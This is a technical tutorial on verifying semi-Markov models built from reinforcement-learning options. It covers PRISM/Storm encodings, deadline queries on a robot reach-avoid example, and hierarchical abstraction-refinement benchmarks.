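# Probabilistic Model Checking of Semi-Markov Models Built from Options

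## Options, semi-Markov decision processes and probabilistic model checking

Probabilistic model checking automatically computes how likely a system with random behaviour is to meet a precisely stated requirement, such as reaching a goal without first hitting a hazard, using a mathematical model of the system. Options come from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which software learns to act from rewards. An option is a long stretch of behaviour, such as "cross the corridor", that a planner can treat as a single choice.

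Options can help with probabilistic model checking because step-by-step models of real systems get very large. Keeping only where each option starts, where it can end and how long it takes gives a much coarser model, a semi-Markov decision process, which a model checker may be able to handle even when the original is too large.

### States, actions and options

The step-by-step model is a Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, and a probability distribution p(s' | s, a) over the next state s' for each state s and action a. Each action takes one time step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy π gives the probability π(s, a) of taking action a in state s.

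A standard small example is a robot moving around a floor of four rooms joined by hallways. It appears in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999), which set out the options framework. Each grid cell is a state, and the actions are up, down, left and right. An action moves the robot in the intended direction with probability 2/3 and in each of the other three directions with probability 1/9. If the move would hit a wall, the robot stays put.

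Getting out of a room takes many such moves, and nobody wants to plan them one at a time. An option is a triple (I, π, β):

- I, the initiation set, contains the states in which the option may start.
- π is the option's internal policy, which picks the actions while the option runs.
- β is the termination rule, where β(s) is the probability that the option ends on arriving in state s.

An option starts in some state in I, and π picks an action. The environment moves to a new state s', where the option either ends, with probability β(s'), or continues with another action from π. When it ends, a higher-level policy over options picks the next option from those that may start in the current state. In the four rooms, a hallway option can start anywhere in its room or in the room's other hallway, follows a shortest path to its target hallway, and ends as soon as the robot is outside the room.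 An ordinary action is an option that always lasts exactly one step.

A termination rule β that depends only on the current state cannot stop an option after fifty steps, because the state does not record how long the option has been running. To support time-outs, Sutton and colleagues also allow options whose policy and termination rule depend on everything that has happened since the option started, but on nothing earlier.

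### Why choosing among options gives a semi-Markov process

When the robot is halfway across a room, the odds of its next move depend on both its cell and the hallway it is heading for. So the sequence of cells it visits under a policy over options is generally not Markov. But when one option has ended and the robot picks the next, what happens from then on depends only on the current state and the option it picks.

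A semi-Markov decision process (SMDP) is a decision process in which each choice takes a random amount of time, and both that time and the next state depend only on the current state and the choice. Sutton and colleagues prove in their first theorem, which they abbreviate as "MDP + Options = SMDP", that any MDP with any fixed set of options forms an SMDP if each option runs to its end and we look only at the moments of choice.

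An SMDP needs, for each state s and option o, the joint distribution of outcome and duration:

P(s', k | s, o) = the probability that option o, started in s, ends in s' after exactly k steps.

Summing the joint distribution over all k gives the outcome distribution, P(s' | s, o), which is the probability that the option ends in each state, regardless of when. Weighting each k by its probability and summing over both s' and k gives the expected duration. The joint distribution matters because an option may succeed quickly and fail slowly, or the reverse, and separate tables of outcomes and durations would lose that link.

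Reinforcement learning often does not need the full distribution over end states and durations. For planning with discounted rewards, Sutton and colleagues multiply each P(s', k | s, o) by γ^k, where γ is a discount factor below 1, and sum over k. The result is one number for each end state that combines likelihood and delay. This is enough to compute a discounted value, but a likely late arrival and an unlikely early one can produce the same number. Checking a deadline, such as whether the robot arrives within 30 steps, therefore requires keeping the probability of each duration.

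In *Exploration-Exploitation in MDPs with Options*, Fruit and Lazaric (2017) include in the coarse model only the states in which some option can start or end. They require every option to end in finite time with probability 1, because otherwise an option might never return control. They also require that at least one option can start wherever an option can end, so that the robot doesn't get stuck with nothing to choose.

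Even this set can be larger than necessary. In the four rooms, hallway options can start in any cell of a room, so the set includes every cell. But a robot that begins in a hallway and uses only hallway options makes nearly all its choices in hallways. The exception is that it can slip on its first move into the neighbouring room, where the option ends at once. An entry state is a state where an option can begin because the previous option ended there, and these are the states a coarse model has to include.

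### A running example

The following sections use one small coarse model. A robot stands at A and wants to reach the goal G without entering the unsafe state X. At A it has two options, "direct" and "detour".

| Option at A | Ends in | Probability | Duration (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| direct | G (goal) | 0.90 | 4 |
| direct | A (back at the start) | 0.08 | 10 |
| direct | X (unsafe) | 0.02 | 2 |
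| detour | G (goal) | 0.95 | 12 |
| detour | A (back at the start) | 0.049 | 20 |
| detour | X (unsafe) | 0.001 | 6 |

The first row gives P(G, 4 | A, direct) = 0.90. Both G and X are final, and a robot that returns to A chooses again. Each outcome has a single duration to keep the arithmetic short, but a real option would have a range of durations for each state where it can end. One attempt at "direct" is twenty times as likely to end in X as one attempt at "detour", but when it succeeds, it reaches the goal in a third of the time.

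### What a model checker takes in and returns

PRISM and Storm are widely used probabilistic model checkers, and both are free. The user supplies a model and a property to check. A model in PRISM's input language consists of variables and commands. Each command has a condition under which it applies and a list of possible updates with their probabilities. Storm accepts this language and others. The user writes the property in a temporal logic, a formal notation for statements about how a system evolves, such as "the robot never enters X before it reaches G".

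If the property has a threshold ("the probability of reaching G is at least 0.95"), the model checker returns true or false. If the user leaves the threshold open, it returns the probability itself. Simulation estimates this probability from sampled runs. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) explains that Storm instead computes it on the whole model, up to a small numerical error. If the 0.02 in the table should be 0.04, the result will still be precise for the model, but the model won't match the robot.

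The computation itself is not mysterious. Let x(s) be the highest probability of reaching the target from state s without first entering an unsafe state. Then x is 1 in target states, 0 in unsafe ones, and everywhere else

x(s) = max over a of Σ p(s' | s, a) · x(s'), summed over next states s'.

Value iteration starts with x = 0 outside the target and applies this equation repeatedly until the values converge. Other algorithms iteratively improve a policy or solve a linear programme. Linear programming has the better worst-case guarantee, but the experiments in *The revised practitioner's guide to MDP model checking algorithms* (2026), on three benchmark sets and two model checkers, suggest that optimistic value iteration is a sensible default.

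### One policy or all of them

The "max" in that equation is the user's choice. An MDP does not specify which actions are taken, so the probability of reaching G has no single value.

Fixing a policy gives every choice known odds and turns the MDP into a Markov chain, a model with probabilities and no choices, in which each state has exactly one probability of reaching G. Alternatively, we can leave the choices open and compute the lowest or highest probability over all policies. According to Storm's *Properties* page, a query that asks for a number on such a model must specify which one, using `Pmin` or `Pmax`. If the property instead sets a probability threshold, it holds only if every policy satisfies it, as Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker define it in *Probabilistic Model Checking*. The same calculation can also be used for design instead of verification, since a model checker that finds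 the best value can return a policy that achieves it.

The two kinds of answer can differ widely. Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, trained policies for several small games and checked them both ways. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, the trained policy got across with probability 0.7, while the best case over all policies was 1.0. In Avoidance, where an agent dodges two moving obstacles on a grid, the trained policy collided within 100 steps with probability 0.84, while the worst case over all policies was 1.0. Neither 1.0 describes the trained agent, but a low worst-case figure is still very useful because it is an upper bound for any policy someone later installs.

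In a coarse model, "all policies" means all policies over options, with the behaviour inside each option already fixed. Sutton and colleagues point out that the best value achievable with a restricted set of options may be lower than the best achievable with primitive actions. Similarly, the worst sequence of options may be much safer than the worst sequence of single steps. A worst case from the coarse model therefore covers every way of combining these options, but it does not apply to a robot that abandons an option halfway.

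### Three queries

Most of the checking in later sections uses three queries.

The reach-avoid probability is the probability of reaching a target without first entering an unsafe state. Storm's syntax for it uses the "until" operator U. For the running example, the query for the best case is `Pmax=? [ !"unsafe" U "goal" ]`, where `!` means "not".

A deadline property adds a time limit, so replacing `U` with `U<=30` requires the robot to reach the goal within 30 steps. This changes the best policy as well as the probability of success, because the right choice can now depend on how much time is left. Kwiatkowska and colleagues give an example in which a robot on a six-cell grid has three steps to reach a goal. If it arrives in a certain cell after one step, it should go east, which gives it a 0.9 chance of success. If it arrives there after two steps, it should go west, because it can no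 longer reach the goal in time by going east. The step bound can be misleading in coarse models because it counts transitions, and one transition in the running example stands for between 2 and 20 time steps.

The expected time is the average number of steps until the system reaches a target. To calculate it, the modeller assigns a reward of 1 to every time step and PRISM adds up the rewards. PRISM returns infinity if there is any chance of never reaching the target, because a run that never reaches it accumulates time forever. Both options in the table can end in X, so the expected time to reach G alone is infinite whatever the robot does. The usable query is the expected time to reach either G or X.

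### Why anyone wants a coarse model

Flat models, the original step-by-step ones, become too large for memory. Most techniques for probabilistic model checking need the full system in memory and have to solve what Storm's developers call "gigantic equation systems", with one unknown per state. The number of states grows quickly because each state is a combination of values for everything the model tracks. A robot on a floor of 100 by 100 cells, with four headings and 100 battery levels, has four million states. Adding a second such robot to the same floor raises the count to sixteen trillion.

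Fixing the policy first sometimes makes the model smaller, because the tool then builds only the states that the policy can reach from the initial state. The saving depends on the policy. Gross and Spieker checked trained policies that choose their actions partly at random, and in all four of their tests the policy could reach every state in the full model.

Another way to address the problem is to use a coarse model, which omits the states that the robot only passes through. Someone then has to supply the joint distribution for every option in a form the tools accept. Neither PRISM nor Storm lists semi-Markov decision processes among the models it supports, so the durations have to be translated before either tool can use them.

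## Building the coarse model and choosing what to check on it

A modeller should choose the property to check before building the coarse model, because the property determines which states must end an option early and how much of the joint distribution P(s', k | s, o) to keep. Checking whether the robot ever reaches G safely requires much less of this distribution than checking whether it does so within 15 steps.

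### Finding the coarse states

The coarse states are the ones in which the robot may have to choose an option, plus the final ones. A short search finds them by starting from the initial state and adding every state in which an option that can start there can end. It repeats this for each added state until it finds no new ones. In the four rooms, if the robot starts in a hallway and uses only hallway options, the twelve coarse states are the four hallways and the eight cells next to them, into which it can slip on its first move.

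*Abstraction-Refinement for Hierarchical Probabilistic Models* (Junges and Spaan, 2022) divides the flat model into blocks of states and requires each block to have exactly one entry state, so one analysis per block is enough. The four rooms don't meet this requirement, since a robot can enter each room through either of two doors. The modeller therefore has to analyse each option once for every state in which it can start, because the odds of crossing a room depend on which door the robot starts from.

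### Why options must stop at unsafe and target states

An option's termination rule doesn't depend on the property being checked. A "cross the corridor" option ends at the far door, and it continues even if the robot enters a hazardous cell on the way. A path in the flat model includes every cell the robot visits, but a coarse path contains only the states where options start and end. Kwiatkowska and colleagues formally define a path as satisfying "not unsafe until goal" if it contains a goal state and every state before that one is safe, so a hazardous cell that isn't on the path can't make the formula false.

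In the running example, "direct" enters X after two steps in 2% of its runs. Suppose the robot would then drive on and reach G. If the modeller records only where the option ends, the table for "direct" lists 0.92 for G and 0.08 for A, with no entry for X. A model checker then computes that repeating "direct" reaches G safely with probability 1, which makes it look better than "detour" at 0.999. The correct probability for "direct" is 0.978. More numerical precision won't fix this, because the error is already in the table the model checker is given.

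The remedy is to make every unsafe state and every target state absorbing before computing anything about the options. The system never leaves an absorbing state, and an option that reaches one ends there. In *Compositional planning in Markov decision processes*, Liu and Fu (2018) make goal states and unsafe states absorbing in the problem that each option solves, and the option's policy maximises the probability of reaching a goal state while avoiding unsafe ones. The change affects only the model. A real robot may well drive on through the hazard, but nothing it does after entering the hazard can make the property true.

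Target states also need to be absorbing. A robot that passes through its target in the middle of an option has succeeded, and omitting the visit from the coarse path would understate the probability of success. The order of visits matters too, because a run that reaches the target at step 3 and a hazard at step 5 satisfies the property, but a run that reaches the hazard first violates it. If both kinds of state are absorbing, the option ends at whichever comes first.

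The drawback is that the coarse model is now specific to one property. If someone moves the hazard zone, the modeller has to recompute every option that might cross the old zone or the new one. For a task with several stages, such as "visit R1 or R2, and after that R3", Liu and Fu translate the formula into a finite automaton, a small graph that tracks how much of the task the robot has completed. In each state of the automaton, entering some regions advances the task and entering others makes it fail. Each basic option aims for one region that advances the task while avoiding those that make it fail. A coarse state then pairs the robot's location with its progress through the task.

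A modeller can instead let options run to the end and use a flag to record whether they touched X, so that "ended at G after touching X" and "ended at G without touching X" are separate outcomes. This gives the same reach-avoid probability as cutting options short and also preserves what happens after a violation, but it needs a bigger table.

### Computing the joint distribution

Fix a starting state s and an option o, with the unsafe and target states already absorbing. Let f_k(x) be the probability that the option is still running, in flat state x, after k steps. At the start f_0(s) = 1. The option's policy and the flat model together give the odds of each move:

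q(y | x) = Σ π(x, a) · p(y | x, a), summed over actions a.

Of the probability that arrives in y, the share β(y) belongs to runs that end there, and the rest belongs to runs that go on:

P(y, k+1 | s, o) = β(y) · Σ f_k(x) · q(y | x)

f_{k+1}(y) = (1 − β(y)) · Σ f_k(x) · q(y | x)

Both sums run over the flat states x. Repeating the two lines for k = 0, 1, 2, … gives the whole joint distribution.

Suppose a corridor with two cells, c0 and c1, leads to G. Each step moves the robot forward with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves it where it is. Starting from c0, it reaches G after exactly two steps with probability 0.81, after three with 0.162 and after four with 0.0243. The robot eventually reaches G with probability 1, but the number of steps it takes has no upper bound.

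If there is no deadline to check, the coarse model can be built more simply. For each block, Junges and Spaan build a small MDP from the block's states, the states it can exit to, and a sink that follows those exits. They compute the probability of each exit and the expected reward collected on the way, then use these as the transition probabilities and rewards of a "macro-level" MDP. Analysing each block separately requires assuming that the best policy inside it doesn't depend on the rest of the system. Options don't need this assumption because their internal policies are already fixed. If the reward counts time steps, the macro-level MDP stores a single mean duration for each visit to a block, which is enough to compute expected times but not to check deadlines.

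Without a flat model, the modeller can run the option many times from s and count how often each pair (s', k) occurs.

### Failures and time-outs

For each state and option, the probabilities have to sum to 1, and PRISM reports an error when those in a command don't. The missing probability often belongs to runs that nobody planned for, such as those where a wheel jams or the robot gets wedged behind a door. Dropping those runs and scaling up the other probabilities is a serious mistake. In the X row of "direct", this would change 0.90 and 0.08 to about 0.918 and 0.082, and the robot would again reach G with probability 1 in the model.

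Each kind of failure should have its own outcome. A robot that jams permanently goes to a final state, "stuck", which is neither G nor X. Jamming then lowers the probability of reaching the goal but doesn't count as an accident. If the modeller can't tell whether a stuck robot is in danger, the model checker can compute the probability of an accident twice, once with "stuck" labelled safe and once labelled unsafe. The true value lies between the two.

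An option that might never end needs a time-out. With a limit of four steps in the corridor, the robot reaches G with probability 0.9963, is in c1 with probability 0.0036 and is still in c0 with probability 0.0001. Because the option can now end in c1, which the robot previously only passed through, c1 becomes a coarse state and some option must be able to start there. If the robot instead shuts itself down after a time-out, one final state covers time-outs in both c0 and c1.

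### Which numbers each query needs

| Query | What to keep for each state s and option o |
|---|---|
| Reach-avoid probability | P(s' \| s, o) for each end state s' |
| Expected time | P(s' \| s, o) and one mean duration |
| Discounted value | Σ γ^k P(s', k \| s, o), summed over k, for each s' |
| Deadline property | P(s', k \| s, o) for each s' and each k up to the deadline |

The reach-avoid probability does not depend on time. If the robot always picks "direct" at A, its probability x of reaching G satisfies x = 0.90 + 0.08x, because a return to A puts it back in the same situation. So x = 0.90 / 0.92, or about 0.978. Always picking "detour" gives 0.95 / 0.951, or about 0.999. These are the lowest and highest values over all policies, so a requirement that the robot reach G with probability at least 0.97 holds for any mix of the two options.

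For the expected time, let d(s, o) be the mean duration of option o from s. The shortest expected time e until the robot reaches G or X satisfies

e(s) = min over o of [ d(s, o) + Σ P(s' | s, o) · e(s') ], summed over next states s'.

One attempt at "direct" takes 4.44 steps on average and one attempt at "detour" takes 12.386. Allowing for returns to A, the expected times are about 4.8 and 13.0 steps. The equation uses only the mean over all outcomes, so it doesn't matter that "direct" crashes quickly and returns slowly. A crash after two steps therefore lowers the expected time, and an option that nearly always crashed at once would have the lowest expected time. For this reason, the expected time should be read together with the reach-avoid probability. Computing the expected time of successful runs alone, about 4.9 steps for "direct", requires a separate mean for each outcome.

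Discounting can reverse the ranking. If arriving at G after k steps is worth γ^k, then "direct" is worth 0.932 and "detour" 0.877 with γ = 0.99, but 0.974 and 0.986 with γ = 0.999. Liu and Fu's definition allows γ below 1, in which case they call the result a discounted probability of success. This quantity is reasonable to maximise, but it should not be compared with a safety threshold in place of the actual probability of success.

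### Deadlines

Let V(s, t) be the highest probability of reaching the target safely from s when t steps remain. V is 1 in target states and 0 in unsafe ones. Everywhere else

V(s, t) = max over o of Σ P(s', k | s, o) · V(s', t − k), summed over s' and over k ≤ t.

An outcome that takes k steps contributes nothing if k > t, and otherwise leaves t − k steps for the rest of the journey. Every option takes at least one step, so V(s, t) depends only on values for shorter deadlines, and we can fill in the table from t = 0 upwards without iterating to convergence.

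With 13 steps left at A, "direct" succeeds with probability 0.90 and "detour" with probability 0.95. A failed attempt at "direct" that returns to A uses ten steps, and the remaining three are too few for another try. With 15 steps left, there is time for a second attempt, which raises the total for "direct" to 0.90 + 0.08 × 0.90 = 0.972, while "detour" stays at 0.95.

| Steps left at A | Best choice | Probability of reaching G in time |
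|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | G is out of reach | 0 |
| 4–11 | direct | 0.90 |
| 12–13 | detour | 0.95 |
| 14–21 | direct, and direct again after a return | 0.972 |
| 22–23 | direct, but detour after a return | 0.976 |
| 24–31 | detour, but direct after a return | 0.994 |

The best first option changes three times as the deadline grows. With a deadline of 22 steps, the best policy also picks different options at the same place, depending on how much time is left. Hahn and Hartmanns (2016), in *Efficient Algorithms for Time- and Cost-Bounded Probabilistic Model Checking*, cite the general result that some best policy always makes the same choice in the same state when there is no bound, but a best policy may also have to take into account the cost so far when accumulated cost is bounded.

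A deadline query treats arriving late and crashing as equally bad. With 15 steps, the best policy is "direct", which crashes within the deadline with probability 0.0216, compared with 0.001 for "detour". Under "direct", the robot is about two percentage points more likely to arrive on time but more than twenty times as likely to crash. A modeller who cares whether the robot is late or crashes should check the probability of reaching X separately, or use PRISM's multi-objective queries, which can maximise one probability over the policies that keep another below a stated limit.

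### Encodings for PRISM and Storm

PRISM's current manual lists discrete-time and continuous-time Markov chains, MDPs, probabilistic timed automata and partially observable models. Storm's page on model types describes both kinds of Markov chain, MDPs and Markov automata, which combine an MDP's choices with random delays. None of these is semi-Markov, so the durations must be encoded in one of them, and which adequate encoding needs the least computation depends on the query.

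For a reach-avoid probability, the coarse model is an ordinary MDP with one action per option and no durations. For an expected time, the modeller adds each option's mean duration as a reward. PRISM assigns transition rewards by action label and a condition on the current state, so "direct" can have a reward of 4.44, but not separate rewards of 4 for ending in G and 10 for ending in A. The mean duration is enough to compute an expected time, but not the probability of meeting a deadline.

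For deadlines, the modeller needs one branch for each pair of outcome and duration. In an MDP, PRISM's time bounds count transitions, so each branch has to lead into a countdown that uses up the right number of them:

```
mdp

module robot
  s : [0..2] init 0;    // 0 = A, 1 = G, 2 = X
  w : [0..19] init 0;   // steps still to wait

  [direct] s=0 & w=0 -> 0.90:(s'=1)&(w'=3)
                      + 0.08:(s'=0)&(w'=9)
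                      + 0.02:(s'=2)&(w'=1);
  [detour] s=0 & w=0 -> 0.95:(s'=1)&(w'=11)
                      + 0.049:(s'=0)&(w'=19)
                      + 0.001:(s'=2)&(w'=5);
  [] w>0 -> (w'=w-1);
  [] s>0 & w=0 -> true;
endmodule

label "goal" = s=1 & w=0;
```

Choosing an option takes one step and the countdown takes the others, so a four-step outcome starts with w = 3. Every transition now takes one time step, and `Pmax=? [ F<=15 "goal" ]` should return 0.972. The query doesn't need to mention X, because the robot never leaves it. The countdown is exact, but it increases the number of states from three to 38.

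Another encoding keeps the long transitions and gives each branch a cost equal to its duration. The query is then the probability of reaching G at a total cost of at most 15. Hahn and Hartmanns attach costs to triples of state, action and next state, so two durations that lead to the same end state need separate intermediate states. The traditional way to check such a query is to add a variable for the cost so far, which multiplies the number of states by up to the size of the bound. Hahn and Hartmanns give three algorithms that avoid this, and implement them in mcsta. The algorithms require every cost to be 0 or 1, so they replace a larger cost with a chain of unit steps, much like the countdown above. They return the probability for every bound up to the one requested, so a single run would produce the whole deadline table. Storm's list of publications includes two papers, from 2018 and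 2020, on MDPs with bounds on several costs at once.

PRISM's probabilistic timed automata offer a third way to handle deadlines. They are MDPs with clocks, so a deadline refers to elapsed time instead of a count of transitions. Each branch resets a clock x and leads to a waiting location. The conditions x ≤ 4 for staying and x ≥ 4 for leaving force a wait of exactly four time units. The location where the robot chooses must not let time pass, or a policy could idle there and make the lowest probability of success 0.

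Clocks also help when the modeller knows only a range for the wait. Changing the two conditions to x ≤ 5 and x ≥ 3 allows any wait between three and five units. `Pmax` then maximises over waits as well as options, which gives an optimistic result, while `Pmin` minimises over both and gives a pessimistic one.

Continuous time is harder. In Storm's continuous-time models, every delay follows an exponential distribution, which is memoryless, meaning that the remaining time has the same distribution however long the robot has been driving. Real manoeuvres aren't memoryless. If we replace the fixed 12 steps of a successful "detour" with an exponential delay with mean 12, only 66% of those runs finish within 13 steps in the model, although all of them actually do.

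The usual fix is a phase-type distribution, which links several exponential phases. According to lecture slides on PRISM's website, such distributions can approximate any other arbitrarily closely, but a fixed duration needs a great many phases. With 100 equal phases, the probability of finishing within 13 steps is still only about 80%. If the flat model already runs in discrete steps, the countdown is better because it reproduces any finite table of durations exactly.

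### Algorithms for semi-Markov models

Once a policy over options is fixed, no choices remain and the coarse model is a semi-Markov chain. *Beyond memoryless distributions* (López, Hermanns and Katoen, 2001) gives algorithms for directly checking semi-Markov chains with delays of any distribution against properties written in continuous stochastic logic. Others had already used this logic, a language for timed properties, on chains with exponential delays.

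With exponential delays, "the probability of reaching G within five minutes from now" has one value for each state. In a semi-Markov chain, it also depends on how long the system has already been in that state. For options, it is natural to measure the five minutes from the moment an option is chosen, as V(s, t) does.

General delays in continuous time turn the sum over k in the deadline recursion into an integral:

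V(s, t) = Σ ∫ p(s', u | s) · V(s', t − u) du, with u running from 0 to t,

where p(s', u | s) is the density of moving to s' after a delay of u. The unknown function V now appears inside the integral, and in general a program can only approximate the solution. Options that run in discrete steps avoid the problem because their sum is finite.

For models that still have choices, the theory mostly concerns exponential delays. *Continuous-Time Markov Decisions based on Partial Exploration* (2018) defines optimal time-bounded reachability as the highest or lowest probability, over all policies, of reaching the goal before the delays add up to more than T. This is the same quantity as V(s, t), but for a narrower class of delays. Even so, Butkova's doctoral thesis describes computing it as one of the most challenging problems for Markov automata, and develops an algorithm that approximates it with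 a guaranteed error bound. Encoding an option model with phase-type delays therefore replaces an exact recursion with an approximate solution of an approximate model. I see little reason to do that unless the durations are actually continuous.

Simplifying the table of durations can distort a model's probabilities, and the total variation distance between the original and simplified chains bounds the distortion. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two chains give to the same event. Bacci, Bacci and colleagues prove in *On the total variation distance of Semi-Markov chains* that it equals the largest difference in probability over the properties expressible in a standard timed logic. If a modeller rounds the durations and, for a given policy, the new chain lies within 0.01 of the old one, no deadline probability under that policy has moved by more than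 0.01.

### What a verdict covers

A verdict covers policies that choose at random, remember the past or depend on time, but not policies that interrupt an option. If an operator stops "direct" after three steps, the robot is in a cell that has no entry in the model, so neither 0.978 nor 0.999 applies to what happens next.

Sutton and colleagues proved that if a robot switches options whenever another has a higher value, its expected return is at least as high as if it never interrupted an option. The proof doesn't cover interruptions for other reasons, such as a low battery or a nervous operator.

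The sound way to model an interruption is to put it inside the option. For example, "direct, but stop if the battery runs low" is a new option with its own end states and its own joint distribution, which the modeller computes from the flat model or measures in the same way as for the other options. Adding an "abort" command to the countdown would give the wrong risk. In that encoding, the model draws the outcome when the option starts and stores it in the waiting state, so a policy that could abort during the countdown would use information no real robot has. It would cancel exactly the runs on their way to X, and the computed risk would fall to zero.

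## The case for computing each option's outcomes from a known model

A modeller who already has a flat model of the robot and its surroundings can calculate each option's outcome distribution from it and does not need to estimate it. Verification researchers who work this way analyse each part of the system separately, join the results and check the whole. They want the answer the flat model would have given, or at least bounds certain to contain it.

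Rare failures are a good reason to calculate an option's outcomes rather than estimate them from test runs. In the running example, "detour" enters X in one attempt in a thousand. A thousand test runs would show no such failure with probability 0.37, but a calculation on the flat model always includes it if the model contains it.

### From blocks to a macro-MDP

Junges and Spaan use their single-entry blocks for systems that repeat a similar subtask many times, such as a robot that inspects every room on a floor or a network that routes one packet after another. They call an MDP hierarchical if it divides into such blocks. Any MDP meets this definition if every state is its own block, so the definition is only useful when the blocks are large.

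In their macro-MDP, each block becomes a single state that keeps only the block's exit probabilities and expected reward. They compute these numbers using a fixed policy that collects the highest expected reward before leaving the block. They prove that, under a condition explained below, the macro-MDP and the flat model have the same highest expected reward. The result also covers reachability, because a modeller can express the probability of reaching a state as an expected reward.

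Splitting a flat model of S states into n blocks of equal size turns one large problem into n problems with S/n states each and one with n states. The computer never has to hold the whole flat model in memory, and it needs to analyse identical blocks only once.

### When the best policy for a block is best for the whole

The condition is that the best policies for the separate blocks together form part of a best policy for the whole model. This can easily fail. Suppose a room has two doors, and the robot collects slightly more reward on its way to the left one. The best policy for the room alone is to go left, but if the left door leads to a staircase that the robot tends to fall down, the best policy for the whole building is to go right.

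Junges and Spaan give two situations in which the condition always holds. The block may have a single successor, so every policy exits to the same place, or it may contain no choices, so there is only one policy.

Options with fixed internal policies belong to this second kind, however many exits they have. The modeller can fit them into a hierarchical MDP by giving each option its own copy of the flat states it passes through, with the internal policy already applied. In the running example, choosing "direct" at A would lead into one copy and choosing "detour" into another. An option that can begin in several entry states needs a copy for each one. The macro-MDP then gives exactly the same answer as the flat model would for a robot restricted to these options.

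A task often has two exits, success and failure, with success clearly better. If the options are still to be designed, Junges and Spaan let the policy for such a task maximise the probability of success instead of the reward, and the rest of their method needs only small changes. This substitution works when failing a task never helps with a later one, which the modeller has to judge.

### Bounds from blocks that nobody has analysed yet

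The simplest way to build the macro-MDP is to analyse every block exactly. Junges and Spaan use this as their baseline and call it enumeration. It gets slow when there are many blocks, and one of their test models has 236,802.

Their faster method starts with a range for each unknown probability and reward. A model checker can compute a lower and an upper bound on the final answer from these ranges alone. Analysing a block exactly replaces its ranges with single numbers, which tightens the bounds. The two bounds meet after finitely many steps, and the user can stop earlier with bounds that are guaranteed to be correct.

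Many of the ranges don't need to be tight. Suppose we have analysed "detour" exactly, but know only that "direct" enters X with probability at least 0.01. Then "direct" can't succeed with probability above 0.99, while repeating "detour" succeeds with probability 0.999. So the highest probability of reaching G safely is 0.999, and we can stop without finding out that the true crash probability of "direct" is 0.02. The lowest probability over all policies, however, depends on the exact crash probability of "direct".

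Junges and Spaan also analyse similar blocks together. They describe the blocks by a template, an MDP whose probabilities contain parameters, and each block corresponds to particular parameter values. An existing technique, parameter lifting, then computes bounds that hold for a whole range of parameter values.

The introductory example is a program that repeatedly sends a token over an unreliable channel. In each transmission, the sender tries until the token arrives, and then the receiver sends acknowledgements until one arrives. Every attempt succeeds with probability p, so each half takes 1/p attempts on average and the whole transmission has an expected time of 2/p. p changes between transmissions but always lies between 0.32 and 0.78125.

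Treating all transmissions as one group gives an expected time between 2.56 and 6.25 for each. The full run contains three transmissions, so its expected time lies between 7.68 and 18.75. Junges and Spaan then split the blocks into those with p between 0.32 and 0.4, which take between 5 and 6.25, and those with p between 0.5 and 0.78125, which take between 2.56 and 4. Checking the macro-MDP again gives bounds of 10.12 and 14.25, so this single split narrows the gap between the bounds by more than 60%. The exact answer is about 12.3.

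The full algorithm keeps a queue of such groups and repeats three steps:

1. Take the group with the highest priority, compute bounds for it, and split it in two. If it contains only one block, analyse that block exactly.
2. After every eight rounds, check the macro-MDP with the current ranges to update the bounds on the final answer.
3. Use the best policy found in that check to estimate how often the system visits each block, and update the priorities.

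A group's priority is the width of its range multiplied by the estimated total number of visits to its blocks. A block that the best policy enters forty times matters far more than one it never enters. The algorithm also immediately runs an exact analysis of the most visited blocks. Junges and Spaan added the visit estimates because treating all blocks as equally important worked poorly in early tests.

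If a block has choices and more than one exit, bounds for a whole group have to allow for every policy inside the block, which can make them loose. Options also help here because their internal policies are fixed, so the bounds have to allow for only one policy.

### What the method saved

Junges and Spaan tested LEVEL-UP, a prototype built on Storm, on 15 models of networks, job schedulers and robots. They ran it on a 2020 MacBook with memory limited to 8 GB. The flat models have roughly 10^7 to 10^9 states, and the macro-MDPs have 34,200 to 1,446,551. The table gives run times in seconds for five of the models. "50%", "90%" and "95%" mean that the program stopped when the lower bound reached that fraction of the upper bound.

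| Model and settings | Flat states | Macro states | Blocks | Enumeration | 50% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mail (12) | 10^9 | 1,446,551 | 236,802 | 738 | 16 | 43 | 130 |
| corr (11, 8, 200) | 10^8 | 254,376 | 624 | 689 | 51 | 313 | 568 |
| corr1 (25, 20, 75) | 10^8 | 89,136 | 1,632 | 168 | 5 | 44 | 67 |
| netw (30, 50) | 10^8 | 437,823 | 9,801 | 23 | 8 | 33 | 46 |
| netw (50, 80) | 10^8 | 1,025,883 | 9,801 | 62 | 16 | 94 | 112 |

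Refinement was faster than enumeration on all 15 models at 50% precision, on 13 at 90% and on 11 at 95%. On the larger mail model, it reached 95% precision in 130 seconds, while enumeration took 738. On the smaller network model in the table, it took 46 seconds, while enumeration, which analyses everything exactly, took 23. Refinement checks the macro-MDP repeatedly rather than once, and Junges and Spaan say their method is less suitable when those checks take up most of the time.

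The experiments don't include run times for the flat models. Junges and Spaan argue that about 10^8 states is the most that fits in 8 GB, which makes a flat check impossible or nearly so for most of their models. Two of the 15 models have only about 10^7 states, though, so a flat check might have worked for those. The evidence that dividing the model saves memory is therefore stronger than the evidence that it saves time.

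Whether 95% precision is enough depends on which probability is being bounded. Suppose a robot always picks "direct" and succeeds with probability 0.978. Bounds of 0.95 and 1 would meet the 95% criterion, but we couldn't tell from them whether the robot meets a requirement of 0.97. The probability of a crash is about 0.022, and if we bound that instead, the same criterion allows a gap of only about 0.001. For a safety requirement, it is usually better to bound the probability of failure.

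### Joining parts that have several entrances and exits

A room usually has more than one door, and the robot can use each door in both directions. *Compositional Probabilistic Model Checking with String Diagrams of MDPs* (Watanabe, Eberhart and colleagues, 2023) allows for this by building a large MDP from smaller ones with numbered entrances and exits. The modeller connects the exits of one part to the entrances of another, places parts side by side, or leads an exit back to an earlier entrance to form a loop. The resulting plan is a string diagram, a notation from category theory.

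If the policy inside each part is fixed, two numbers for each entrance i and exit j describe everything that matters for reachability and expected reward:

- p(i, j) is the probability that a run entering at i leaves at j.
- r(i, j) is the average reward of runs from i, where a run that doesn't leave at j counts as zero.

Suppose part C leads into part D, with no way back. The numbers for the combined part are

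p(i, j) = Σ p_C(i, k) · p_D(k, j)

r(i, j) = Σ [ p_C(i, k) · r_D(k, j) + r_C(i, k) · p_D(k, j) ]

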